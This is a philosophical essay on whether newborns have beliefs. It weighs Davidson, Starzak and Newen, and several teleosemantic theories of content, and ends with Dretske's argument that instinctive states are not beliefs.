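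Roskies replies that the argument fails however we understand "the concept of belief". If it means being able to ascribe false beliefs to others, then either children can do this only after they start saying things like "I think the ball is under the bed", which makes the second premise false, or babies can do it before they speak, which makes the third false.

Davidson probably meant something less demanding, the idea that things may not be as one takes them to be. He suggested that surprise is a sign of having this idea, because being surprised means noticing that one was wrong. Roskies responds that infants show surprise before they have language. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed 5-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. The infants looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one toy than when it revealed two.

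This response overlooks the possibility that infants who look longer have registered a mismatch without recognising that they had made a mistake. Davidson could insist that only recognising the mistake counts as surprise, but he would then need to show that this recognition requires language. Roskies has a better objection to that step. Two creatures can respond to the same object by acting on it together, without speaking. Triangulation also cannot be what first gives a baby the idea of a world outside its mind, because the baby must already take the other person to be part of that world.

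Ruth Barcan Marcus took belief to be a relation to a possible state of affairs, and thought that to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act as though that state of affairs obtains. She rejected the view that believing is silently assenting to a sentence, which makes Davidson's conclusion tempting because it implies that creatures without sentences have no beliefs. She considered it plain that animals and young children have beliefs and make choices before or without speech. Someone who agrees with Davidson will say that this assumes what she needs to show. Still, we can usefully explain a thirsty dog's behaviour by what it takes to be in its bowl, and Davidson needs to give a reason to think the explanation is false.

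*How to ascribe beliefs to animals* (Starzak and Newen, 2020) sets out another of Davidson's arguments in detail. Suppose a dog chases a squirrel and then barks up a tree. Davidson thought that a belief is about squirrels because of its place among countless other beliefs, such as that squirrels are animals and that trees are plants. The dog lacks most of these, he argued, so it has no belief about squirrels. Stich drew the weaker conclusion that the dog may have beliefs but we can never say what they are.

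Starzak and Newen reply that no two people have exactly the same web of beliefs either. They borrow an example in which a boy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother explains that he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Her explanation is good even if he doesn't know his teacher's name. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, adds that if we compare what dogs and humans can tell apart, we can describe a dog's belief without including anything the dog doesn't grasp, though the description will be long-winded.

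The philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes how a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" at first rules out only some of the possibilities that an adult would. The same approach would work for a newborn, whose state might rule out a blank wall but not a card with three blobs on it. If the baby has a belief, it is less specific than "there is a face". A state this vague could still be a belief, but it shouldn't be described in adult terms.

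### Criteria for animal belief

Starzak and Newen propose criteria that researchers can apply to animals without deciding in advance exactly what the animals believe:

- The creature has information that is not tied to one goal or one action. It can combine the information with other information and with different goals.
- The information has some structure. For example, the creature can represent one object as having several properties, and several objects as sharing a property.
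- The creature picks up new information, recognises when it concerns the same object or kind of situation, and adjusts when the evidence changes.

Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid triggers this, so we can predict what an ant will do once we know it has detected the smell. By contrast, knowing that someone believes it will rain doesn't tell us whether they will take an umbrella.

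Learning alone is not enough to meet the first criterion. A piping plover that sees a predator near its nest pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. The bird can learn that certain people are harmless, but it uses what it learns only to decide when to put on the display. Rats do better on this criterion. They can learn that ordinary food in one arm of a maze in the morning means there will be chocolate in a different arm at midday, and they can quickly update these expectations. Starzak and Newen think this involves separate representations of the food, the place and the time, which the rat can recombine.

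Starzak and Newen conclude that states can be more or less belief-like. Even a single species may use some information more flexibly than other information. Vervet monkeys, for example, respond to each kind of predator with a particular escape, but use what they know about social relationships in many ways. Starzak and Newen are willing to ascribe a simple kind of belief even to bees. Millikan would treat bees' inner marks for nectar as both describing and directing.

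They also say that the abilities humans share with many animals justify ascribing beliefs about objects to infants. However, the hidden-object experiments they cite did not test newborns. A newborn's response to faces resembles the plover's display more than the rat's search, because looking is the only thing a newborn is known to do with the information.

Newborns do better on the other two criteria. In 1991 Alan Slater and colleagues reported that newborns who had seen two striped patterns later looked longer at a pattern that combined a familiar colour and angle in a new way. This suggests that they had recorded which colour went with which angle, but not that they could use this information for anything else. Newborns also learn. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer reported that babies less than three days old changed the timing of their sucking when this let them hear their mother's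 voice rather than another woman's.

The best candidate for a newborn's belief may be that sucking in a certain rhythm brings the mother's voice. But the babies may have simply repeated what had been rewarding, without expecting anything in particular. Psychologists who study animal learning have a way to tell the difference. Experimenters could first teach newborns that one rhythm brings the mother's voice and another brings music. They would then play the voice until the babies lost interest in it, and finally let them suck with no sound. Babies who knew what each rhythm brought should immediately favour the one for music, while babies who had only formed a habit should go on as before, since they would have had no chance to unlearn it.

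Almost everyone except Davidson would accept a positive result as good evidence of belief. But the belief would not be innate, because the babies would have learned it in the laboratory. Showing that newborns have beliefs may therefore be easier than showing that any of those beliefs are innate.

| Theory | What it takes to believe that a face is there | Verdict on a newborn who follows faces |
|---|---|---|
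| Representationalism | A representation of the face that is available for reasoning and action | No evidence of belief yet |
| Dispositionalism | Acting, feeling and thinking like someone who believes it | Too faint a match |
| Dennett's interpretationism | Behaviour that is much easier to predict if we ascribe the belief | No belief, because a simple rule works as well |
| Davidson's view | The idea that one could be wrong, which requires language | No beliefs of any kind |
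| Starzak and Newen's criteria | Flexible, structured information that responds to evidence | Slightly belief-like at most |

### Would a thermostat be a believer?

If a belief were any internal state that varies with the world and guides behaviour, newborns would more easily count as having beliefs, but so would a simple thermostat. It contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating, so by this standard it believes that the room is cold. Most people take this as a sign that the theory is too lenient, and there are several ways to avoid this result.

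Dennett can say that the intentional stance gains us nothing here, because we can predict what the thermostat will do from the temperature and the setting. But he accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs, because it is much easier to predict its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by working through its program.

Starzak and Newen can say that the thermostat is inflexible, since it uses information about temperature for only one thing. A more advanced heating system might learn when people are usually at home, but like the plover, it would only adjust when it does the same thing.

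The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a third answer, which he applied to bacteria. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, they swim towards magnetic north, which takes them into deeper water, away from oxygen that would poison them. Dretske thought the magnets represent the direction of safe water. But he denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because they lack a connected set of systems that represent things and cannot learn by association.

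All three answers also count against saying that newborns believe a face is there, if following faces is the only evidence. They do not show that a newborn is like a thermostat in general. A baby sees, hears and touches, recognises its mother's voice, and learns within days of birth. Starzak and Newen argue that we should ask whether a creature has beliefs at all before asking what it believes. A newborn could have beliefs even if its response to faces never involves one.

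Dretske thought that exactly how rich a creature's representations must be before we call them beliefs was a matter of terminology. If he was right, one might hope to settle it by asking what most people would naturally call a belief.

### How much should intuitions about babies count?

Berent, Platt and Sandoboe (2019), in *People's Intuitions About Innateness*, ran eight experiments on what adults think is inborn. The participants were English speakers recruited online, 20 to 40 in most experiments. In one experiment, participants decided whether each of 32 infant traits was inborn. They said yes 66% of the time for traits involving movement or the senses, but only 36% of the time for cognitive traits, such as expecting objects to move as connected wholes. The more strongly other people associated a trait with thinking, the less likely participants were to consider it inborn.

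In another experiment, 20 participants read about four published studies and predicted whether newborns would show each ability. Only five expected newborns to match the number of sounds they heard to the number of dots they saw, although the study found that newborns do. Seventeen expected newborns to prefer happy faces to angry ones, although that study had tested 7-month-olds. People's intuitions were therefore a poor guide to the evidence, since they credited newborns with too little knowledge and too much sensitivity to emotion.

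Berent and colleagues then told participants that certain traits of birds and imaginary aliens were innate, and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely each trait was to emerge in animals that grew up in isolation. Participants still rated cognitive traits lower than motor ones: 5.74 against 6.13 for birds, and 5.10 against 6.03 for aliens. Berent and colleagues suggest that people think of knowledge as immaterial and inherited traits as material, so the idea of inherited knowledge seems wrong to them.

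The results don't establish that people are biased in the sense of reasoning badly. Suppose I think a motor trait has a 50% chance of being innate and a cognitive trait has a 25% chance. I then learn something about each that is ten times as likely if the trait is innate as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, I should be about 91% sure that the motor trait is innate and 77% sure that the cognitive one is. The second estimate is lower because I started with more doubt, and schooling gives people some reason for that doubt. Berent and colleagues answer that people also have to learn motor skills such as typing and cycling. This shows that the starting assumption may be wrong, but not that people ignored what they were told.

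The participants judged whether knowledge is inborn, not whether babies have beliefs. People may be more willing to attribute beliefs to babies, since parents readily talk about what their babies think. Only experiments can show what newborns can do, but intuitions are better evidence of what the word "belief" means. If a theory implies that thermostats have beliefs, we can reasonably suspect that it is about something other than belief.

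Yet even this authority is limited. Allen points out that people once identified gold by its colour, density and hardness. These were useful starting points, but treating them as a definition before anyone understood atomic structure would have been a mistake. Similarly, comparing babies, animals and adults may show that the flexible use of information marks an important difference between minds. That would be a good reason to reserve the word "belief" for states with this flexibility, even if it meant correcting what parents say about their newborns.

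## Can natural selection give an inborn state its content?

Looking times don't reveal what the state guiding a newborn's eyes represents, so they can't show whether a newborn who follows three blobs on a card has made a mistake. Some philosophers think evolution can settle what a mental state represents, because that depends on the state's biological function, which in turn depends on what natural selection favoured it for. Philosophers call these theories teleosemantics (from the Greek *telos*, "purpose"). The theories cover states much simpler than beliefs, so one of them might explain what the newborn's state represents even if newborns have no beliefs.

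### Functions and mistakes

On the simplest theory of content, which makes no use of functions, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. On this theory, her state represents a cat or a small fox, because either can cause it, so she is right. By the same reasoning, a baby who follows a card is in a state that represents a face or a card, and no baby could misrepresent anything.

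Functions leave room for mistakes because a thing can fail to do what it is for. As *Learning and Selection* (2008) points out, a heart too deformed to pump blood still has the function of pumping blood. Hearts also make a noise, but that is not their function. The philosopher Karen Neander explained the difference in 1991. Roughly, an item's function is whatever earlier items of its type did that helped the creature's ancestors reproduce, and so led selection to favour the genes behind it. Hearts helped by pumping blood, not by making a noise. An item can have a function that most items of its type never perform, since most sperm never fertilise an egg. Functions can also be lost. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying, so some philosophers count only fairly recent selection when they assign functions.

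The account might apply to newborns as follows. Some ancestral babies had a mechanism that responded to face-like patterns by producing a state that turned their eyes and head towards the pattern, which usually belonged to a person. These babies did better than babies without the mechanism, perhaps because they received more care, and the mechanism spread. Its function today is to do whatever gave those babies their advantage, and the content of the state depends on this function. If the function is to register a face, but a card with a face-like pattern triggers the state, the baby has misrepresented the card. The evidence for this history is indirect, since nobody can compare the survival rates of ancestral babies with and without the mechanism.

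Ruth Millikan adds that a representation always stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that uses it. The two are easiest to tell apart when they are different animals, as with the vervet monkey alarm calls that Papineau (2016) discusses in *Teleosemantics*. Monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. A call is true when the listeners' response to it would help them survive.

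Millikan's example is the beaver, which splashes its tail on the water when it senses danger, so that other beavers dive for cover. A splash at a given place and time stands for danger at that place and time, so a change in when or where the splash occurs changes what it represents. In a newborn, the producer would be the part of the visual system that detects the pattern, and the consumer would be the mechanisms that turn the eyes and head. A state that turned the baby to the left would represent something on the left.

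### Caregiver, face or top-heavy pattern?

Millikan and Neander agree that selection matters but disagree about which part of the history of selection determines the content. The standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies.

For Millikan, the content of a state depends on what its consumer, the system that uses the state, needs in order to perform its function. The frog's prey-catching system has the function of getting food. When ancestral systems did this, and so helped frogs to reproduce, there was food where the tongue went. The frog's state therefore represents food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet misrepresents the pellet as food.

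Neander holds that a state's content depends on what the system producing it was selected to respond to. Selection can favour a visual system for responding to a property only if the system can respond to it. A frog's eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. On Neander's theory, the frog's visual state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, although it gets nothing to eat. The theory still allows for mistakes. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

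The frog's visual system also responds to the light that reaches its eyes, but Neander does not want to say that the frog represents light. She points out that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case to show an odd consequence of Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable inner state that red things cause. The mutation spreads only because these kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu might never have seen one and would join a crowd of snorf holding a red flag. On Neander's theory, it represents red. Millikan accepts that the state represents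 the absence of snorf, because she thinks that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. She argues that a tortoise could not otherwise think that there is food ahead, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

The same disagreement arises for the newborn who follows a face. On Millikan's theory, the meaning of the newborn's state depends on how following faces helped babies. If it encouraged adults to look after them, the benefit depended on a caregiver being there, so the state means that a caregiver is there. If it helped them learn what people look like, as Morton and Johnson's account of Conspec suggests, any human face would have provided that benefit, so the state means that a face is there.

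On Neander's theory, we need to know which features the visual system detects. If newborns have only a general preference for top-heavy patterns, the state means that a top-heavy pattern is there. If they turn out to prefer a face-like pattern to an equally top-heavy but lopsided one, it means something closer to "face". The choice of content affects when the baby is mistaken:

| What the baby follows | "A caregiver is there" | "A face is there" | "A top-heavy pattern is there" |
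|---|---|---|---|
| Its mother's face | True | True | True |
| The face of a stranger who ignores it | False | True | True |
| Three blobs on a card, two above one | False | False | True |
| A blank card, because of a fault in its visual system | False | False | False |

Neander argues that her approach fits the science of vision, in which the visual system registers an object's surface features before anything deeper about it. This seems right for the experiments on newborns, because psychologists who want to know why a baby turns towards one pattern and not another need to know which features it responds to. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan's approach by arguing that we ascribe content to make sense of behaviour. Avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. Similarly, the presence of a caregiver is a better reason for turning your head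 than the presence of a top-heavy pattern. But this argument supports Millikan's approach to newborns only if the baby turns its head for a reason, and we have little evidence that it does.

On two compromise proposals, the newborn's state might represent a person. Withrington, writing about animal signals, requires that what a signal represents both benefit the receiver and be among the signal's causes. A person could meet both conditions for a newborn, because people provide the care and cause the state by showing their faces. Manolo Martínez proposes that the frog represents a fly, because flies are the natural kind that explains why small, dark, moving things tend to be nutritious.

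### Fodor on "selection for"

A theory does not explain an inborn state's content if it chooses arbitrarily among caregivers, faces, people and patterns. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that natural selection cannot determine which of these is the content. Suppose that all the flies around a pond are black dots and all the black dots are flies. If selection favours frogs that catch flies, it also favours frogs that catch black dots, because they are the same frogs. But teleosemantics needs a fact about whether selection favoured the frogs *for* catching flies or *for* catching black dots.

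Fodor compares natural selection with Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. Her best-selling zinnias happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so it has nothing equivalent to Granny's intention. Fodor adds that appealing to what Mother Nature wants does not help, because there is no such agent.

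The usual reply is that causes, like Granny's intentions, can determine which of two linked traits was selected for. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through holes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, the balls at the bottom will be green, but they got there because they were small. Fodor himself accepts that a claim about what selection favoured a creature for is partly a claim about causes, and we can investigate such causes without consulting anyone's intentions. If someone replaced the flies with inedible black pellets, frogs that snapped at them would starve, so being food made a difference to the frogs' survival that being a black dot did not make on its own.

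The reply defeats Fodor's general argument, but it works only when one of the two properties has no effect. In most biological cases several properties matter. Neander describes an antelope population in which a change in haemoglobin increases oxygen uptake. The antelopes can then live on higher ground, where they find richer pasture, become healthier and have more young. Selection favoured the change because of all these effects. Similarly, a top-heavy pattern made an ancestral baby turn its head, the person whose face had the pattern looked after the baby, and this care kept the baby alive. Millikan and Neander each add a rule that picks out one link in this chain. Selection explains why all the links matter, but it gives no basis for choosing between the rules.

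Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020) reports an apparent consensus that no proposed solution is convincing. Others think no solution is necessary. Dennett considers this kind of indeterminacy harmless, and Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and argues that it need not spread to the beliefs of human adults.

The most reasonable view seems to be that the newborn's inborn state has only a partly definite content. Nothing newborns are known to do with the state depends on whether it stands for a caregiver, a face or a person, so we have little reason to pick one. Its evolutionary history does rule out many other contents, such as that there is a blank wall ahead. The content could become more definite as the baby grows and starts to treat its parents differently from strangers and pictures differently from people.

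### A baby without ancestors

In 1987 Davidson imagined that particles collided by chance and formed an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman would behave as Davidson did, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Most teleosemantic theories therefore imply that his parts have no functions and his states are not about anything.

Suppose that an exact copy of an hour-old baby forms by chance in the next cot. It cries, roots and follows faces just as the original does. Yet on theories that derive content from natural selection, only the original represents anything, which is hard to accept.

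Millikan and Neander reply that we should not trust our intuitions about imaginary creatures that form by chance. People in 1700 might have thought that water could be something other than H₂O, and they would have been wrong. Representation could similarly turn out to depend partly on history, as being someone's offspring does. An exact copy of your daughter that formed by chance would not be your daughter. Papineau has argued instead that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature is not a counterexample to it.

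Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, thinks that the objection survives these replies and gives a less far-fetched version than Swampman, based on the evolution of real organisms. Suppose the tendency to follow faces began with a mutation in one baby. The state that guided the baby's eyes had no history of selection, so on a strict teleosemantic theory it was not about anything. The same state would be about faces in the baby's distant descendants, even if it worked exactly as it did in the first baby.

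Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, tries to find a middle position. He imagines that a copy of him forms while he is having a heart attack. Lalor's heart is malfunctioning, but the copy's heart is not, because it has no function. Lalor argues that the copy's states could still gain content very quickly, because selection over generations is only one way for a creature's states to come to fit its surroundings. If Lalor is waving away a fly when the copy forms, and there is also a fly near the copy, the copy keeps waving only because that fly is there. Lalor thinks the state guiding its hand is by then about the fly. If he is right, the copied baby could represent a face soon after starting to follow one.

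Another response is to drop history from the theory. For Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. The copied baby's state would then have content immediately. But evolution would no longer give the state its content and would only explain how ordinary babies came to have such a state.

The dispute matters more for content than for belief. The two babies could do exactly the same things with their information, so any test of whether they use it flexibly would give the same result for both. If only one of them has beliefs, it must be because the other's states have no content, not because the other lacks an ability.

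### Populations and individuals

In 1990 Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry coined the term "phylogeny fallacy" for the error of using a population's evolution to explain an individual's development. The biologist Ernst Mayr had earlier distinguished the question of why organisms have a trait from that of how the trait comes about and works. For example, saying that a mechanism that responds to faces helped a baby's ancestors to survive does not explain how that particular baby came to have it.

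Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, argues that teleosemanticists generally commit the phylogeny fallacy, which is to treat a fact about evolution as an explanation of development. A theory of content has to explain a state that one individual has now, but a history of selection belongs to a type of trait in a population. Rama thinks teleosemanticists connect the two by assuming that each individual inherits a genetic program for the trait, so that the history of selection seems to explain how the trait develops. He cites passages in which Millikan, Dretske and others describe innate mechanisms or behaviour as genetically programmed.

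These passages are careless, given how much the retina's spontaneous activity and an embryo's own calls can contribute to development. But teleosemantics does not seem to need them, because it is a theory of what a state is about, not of how the state developed. Similarly, an English word means what it does partly because of how earlier speakers used it, but that history does not explain how a particular child learned to pronounce the word.

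The theory needs a connection between the baby's mechanism and those of its ancestors. *Learning and Selection* sets out three conditions for one thing to be a copy or descendant of another. The two must share some properties, the earlier one must cause the later one to exist, and the later one must have some of those properties because the earlier one had them. A mechanism for following faces could meet these conditions even if it depended on waves in the retina as well as on genes, as long as parents reliably pass on whatever produces it.

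The fallacy is a greater risk for someone who argues that newborns must believe there are people around them because the belief would have been useful. A state's usefulness to our ancestors may be a reason to look for it in newborns, but only evidence about newborns can show that they have it without being taught.

### Learned beliefs

Most beliefs have no history of natural selection. Within days of birth a baby recognises its mother's voice, but natural selection could not have favoured recognising that particular woman. Adults have beliefs about protons, which nobody had heard of until recently. Most teleosemanticists start from inborn states and have to extend their theory to learned ones, though Fred Dretske once held that only creatures that can learn have states with definite content.

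Papineau's solution is that learning is a kind of selection. He describes a child who says various colour words while looking at blue things. Adults respond well when the child says "blue", so the belief that produces that word survives and the competing ones disappear.

*Learning and Selection* argues that most learning is not a selection process. Selection involves repeated copying, differences between the copies, and an environment in which some copies produce more copies than others. Waves on a beach grind soft rocks into sand and leave the hard ones, but the hardness of the remaining rocks is not *for* anything, because rocks do not reproduce. A pigeon that learns to peck a button for food comes closer to selection, since successful pecks lead to more pecks. But children can learn words without such encouragement, and infants can tell colours apart at four months, long before anyone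 could reward them for using the right word. Many beliefs also form at a glance, such as the belief that there is a cup on the table, with no series of rival beliefs for the environment to eliminate.

Millikan has a different solution, which she calls derived functions. According to *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery*, when someone uses a screwdriver to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood, their intention gives the screwdriver that function. Biological mechanisms can pass on functions without any intention. For example, an octopus has mechanisms that hide it by changing its skin pattern. The pattern it produces against one patch of seabed may be new in the history of the species, but it still has the function of hiding the octopus there.

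In the same way, selection may have favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise individual faces. In a baby who sees its mother every day, this mechanism produces a state whose function is to recognise her. This account seems more promising than Papineau's proposal, because only the mechanism needs a history of selection. It would fit Conlern, the learning mechanism that Morton and Johnson proposed.

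It is harder to see how derived functions would work for less specialised abilities. It would be circular to say that a general ability to learn has the function of producing true beliefs, because teleosemantics is meant to explain what makes a belief true. Hundertmark (2021) argues in *Explaining how to perceive the new* that Neander's theory cannot even explain how animals perceive properties that none of their ancestors encountered. So teleosemantics is more plausible for a newborn's first states than for much of what the child will later believe.

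### Content without belief

Even if selection gives the newborn's state a content, the state need not be a belief, because teleosemantic theories attribute content very widely. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that they attribute representations to plants and bacteria, where talk of representation adds nothing to the biological explanation. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Nicholas Shea's theory is stricter, because it requires a response that different kinds of input can produce. But a plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes would meet this requirement, at least minimally.

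Some teleosemanticists accept these results, while others add further conditions. Peter Schulte suggests that the producer of a sensory representation must have a constancy mechanism, such as one that registers an object's size correctly whether it is near or far. Newborns may well meet this condition, since Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that newborns can perceive an object's real size at different distances. But meeting it would show only that their vision represents things. Defenders of the more permissive theories have to say what else belief requires, since nobody thinks that a plant believes it is getting dark.

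Papineau's own account of belief starts with desires, each of which has the function of bringing about a certain result. The content of a belief is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that the actions it leads to will satisfy the desires it works with. If I want food and a belief leads me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make my trip succeed. This account applies only to a creature whose beliefs and desires are separate and can combine in different ways. No experiment has shown a newborn's face-following state combining with different desires.

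### Would innate beliefs be true?

If evolution did give us some innate beliefs, perhaps ones that appear later than the first month, Carruthers argues in *The Case for Innate Knowledge* that they would be at least roughly true. In the long run, creatures that act on their beliefs will survive only if those beliefs are true or close to the truth. A person in a desert may be right about where the water is and die before reaching it, or be wrong and stumble on a different oasis, but such luck does not last over many generations. Carruthers concludes that innate beliefs would very likely count as knowledge, because a reliable process would have produced them.

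One objection is that selection can spread a useless trait if it comes with a useful one. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, not because the colour helps anyone survive. An innate belief that spread as a by-product could easily be false, and would be true only by accident. Carruthers replies that it is extremely difficult to see how an innate belief could be a by-product without its truth also having helped, and that the objection fails unless someone proposes a concrete way this could happen.

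This reply puts too much of the burden on the critic. Concrete by-product explanations exist for other inborn tendencies. Newborns' preference for top-heavy patterns might be a by-product of the retina's greater sensitivity to the upper visual field. The psychologist Gary Marcus has suggested that our tendency to cling to what we already think is a by-product of how human memory works. Neither tendency is an innate belief, but the proposals illustrate how evolution can leave lasting biases in how we take in the world without favouring the biases themselves.

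On Millikan's teleosemantic theory, a state's content is the condition that held when the state helped our ancestors. This implies only that the state was true on those occasions, which may have been rare, so the theory supports Carruthers less than it might seem to. Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, gives the example of a barnacle that waves its foot through the water 110 times without success and catches something to eat the next time. The foot is for catching food, although it nearly always fails.

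When one kind of mistake is much more harmful than another, selection can even favour a mechanism that is usually wrong. Suppose an animal hears a rustle, and let p be the probability that a predator made it. The animal loses 100 units of fitness if it fails to flee from a predator, and 1 unit if it flees when there is none. For simplicity, assume it loses nothing by fleeing from a real predator. The expected loss is then 100p from staying and 1 − p from fleeing. Fleeing is better when 100p > 1 − p, which means when p is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%.

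If the animal's detector triggers flight at rustles that have a 5% chance of coming from a predator, 95 out of every 100 alarms are false. The animal loses 95 units to the false alarms but saves 500 through the five real ones, so the detector is well worth having.

Carruthers accepts that perception may work like this, because an animal often has no time to check. He thinks innate beliefs would be more reliable, since they are already in place and do not have to form quickly. But the calculation depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, not on speed. His exception for perception also covers most of what newborns might be born with. If a newborn has any belief about milk or a face, a touch or a pattern has to trigger it, so the mechanism responsible is more like the predator detector than like a belief that is already there.

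But a false alarm is not necessarily a false belief. McKay and Dennett (2009) point out in *The evolution of misbelief* that we look before crossing a road even when we are almost certain that nothing is coming. We believe that there might be a car, and that belief is true even if there is none. If we had to bet our lives on it, we might well bet that no car was coming. Similarly, an animal that flees from a rustle may be following a cautious policy without believing that a predator is there.

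This could be tested by changing how harmful a false alarm is. An animal that believed there was a predator should act accordingly in other ways too, even when a false alarm would be as harmful as a miss. An animal with only a cautious policy should flee less readily as false alarms become more harmful, even if it hears the same sound. The same applies to a newborn who follows a card. Looking at a card does the baby very little harm and missing a caregiver could do it a great deal, so selection could have favoured turning towards anything remotely face-like, without giving the baby a false belief that a face is there.

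McKay and Dennett then ask whether selection ever favours false beliefs themselves. Predator detectors would not be an example even if they did produce beliefs, because their false alarms are a side effect of having the detector and do no good themselves. Similarly, a smoke detector prone to false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but one that made neither mistake would be better still.

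The only useful false beliefs that McKay and Dennett accept as examples are positive illusions, such as unrealistic confidence in one's health or an inflated opinion of one's family. In one study of men with AIDS in the late 1980s, those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. In another study, 86% of parents rated their child as having more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggest that such opinions may help parents look after their children.

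Even these examples are controversial. Millikan points out that living a few months longer need not help spread a person's genes, especially if relatives must spend resources on care. If overconfidence makes people try harder, she adds, we should ask why evolution did not simply make them more motivated. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also think the case for positive illusions is weak, although they believe useful false beliefs are common. Cokely and Feltz (2010) agree that such beliefs are probably far more widespread than McKay and Dennett imply. In their reply to the commentaries, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett defend a position between these critics and those who doubt that any such beliefs exist.

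Carruthers allows that an innate false belief could be useful. For example, people might benefit from believing that a plant has magical powers if it contains a strong medicine. But he thinks selection is unlikely to produce such a belief, because selection takes so long that the belief would have to stay useful in many different circumstances. Positive illusions are a possible exception, since a parent's inflated opinion of a child could be useful almost anywhere.

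His argument is strongest for general assumptions that underlie nearly everything a creature does, such as the assumption that things continue to exist when out of sight. Being wrong about these has no obvious benefit. But selection can fit such assumptions only to the conditions in which a creature's ancestors lived. For example, the assumption that light comes from above was false in the cages where Hershberger raised his chicks.

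## Does an inborn state explain behaviour in the way a belief does?

The assumption that light comes from above guided Hershberger's chicks whether or not it suited the place where they lived. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that inborn states generally guide behaviour in this way and are therefore not beliefs. He accepted that natural selection can give an inborn state content. But he thought that a belief's content must help to explain what a creature does, and that an inborn state's content never explains what an individual does.

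### Triggering and structuring causes

In Dretske's example, he went to the kitchen because he was thirsty and thought there was still a beer in the fridge. But nerve impulses made his muscles contract, and neuroscientists could in principle trace every step of that process, so it is hard to see what difference it made that his belief was about beer. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) quotes Dretske's comparison with a brick that breaks a window. The brick may come from Hoboken, but that has nothing to do with why the glass broke. What a belief is about might be just as irrelevant to the movements it causes.

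Dretske's solution starts from the idea that behaviour is more than movement. If I lift a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. When the rat presses a lever, an internal state C causes a movement M, and the behaviour is the whole process of C causing M. Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause, which sets this process off, from the structuring cause, which explains why C produces M and not some other movement.

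Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The triggering cause is the heat, which set off the thermostat and so started the motor. But this does not explain why anyone connected the thermostat to the garage door rather than the furnace. Perhaps opening the door cools the house, or lets the dog out in warm weather. Dretske thinks the content of a belief belongs in this second kind of explanation. It helps explain how a creature's internal connections came to be as they are, so it does not compete with the nerve impulses that trigger a particular movement.

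Dretske explains representation in terms of indication. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives a definition on which C indicates a condition F if, given certain background conditions, P(F | C) = 1. A wide ring in a tree trunk, for example, indicates that the tree grew well that year. Indication cannot be mistaken, because a ring cannot indicate growth that did not happen. Representation can be mistaken, so C represents F only when it has the function of indicating F, which it can fail to perform.

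Learning can provide such a function. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. A state of its brain already indicates that the light is on, but does not yet affect its paws. After enough rewards, this state makes the rat press the lever. States that indicate other things do not come to have this effect, because only the light went with the reward. So the fact that the state indicated the light helps to explain why it now moves the paw.

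### The argument about instinct

Dretske's case against counting inborn states as beliefs has roughly these steps:

1. A state is a belief only if its content helps to explain what the creature does.
2. What a creature does is a process in which an internal state causes a movement. Content can help to explain this only by helping to explain why that state causes that movement.
3. In learning, a state comes to cause a movement because of what it indicates to that individual.
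4. In instinct, the creature's genes determine which movement the state causes, regardless of what the state indicates to that individual.
5. So the content of a learned state can help to explain what an individual does, but the content of an instinctive state cannot.
6. Therefore, instinctive states are not beliefs.

Dretske's main example of instinct is a moth that dodges bats. Some moths have ears tuned to the high-pitched cries that bats use to find prey, and they dive or swerve when a cry is close. A state in the moth indicates a bat and makes the moth dive. But the state would still have made the moth dive if it had grown up in a place without bats, where something harmless made the same sound. Dretske can say that the state represents bats, because selection may have given it the function of indicating them, but he denies that this moth dives because of what the state represents.

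Step 4 is too simple as it stands. Browne notes that instincts also develop within the individual, and Gottlieb's ducklings needed to hear their own calls in the egg. Dretske can accept this, because his argument requires only that the connection did not form because of what the state indicated to the individual. Waves of activity in a baby's retina may help to build the circuit that later turns its eyes towards faces, but there were no faces in the womb for any state of that circuit to indicate.

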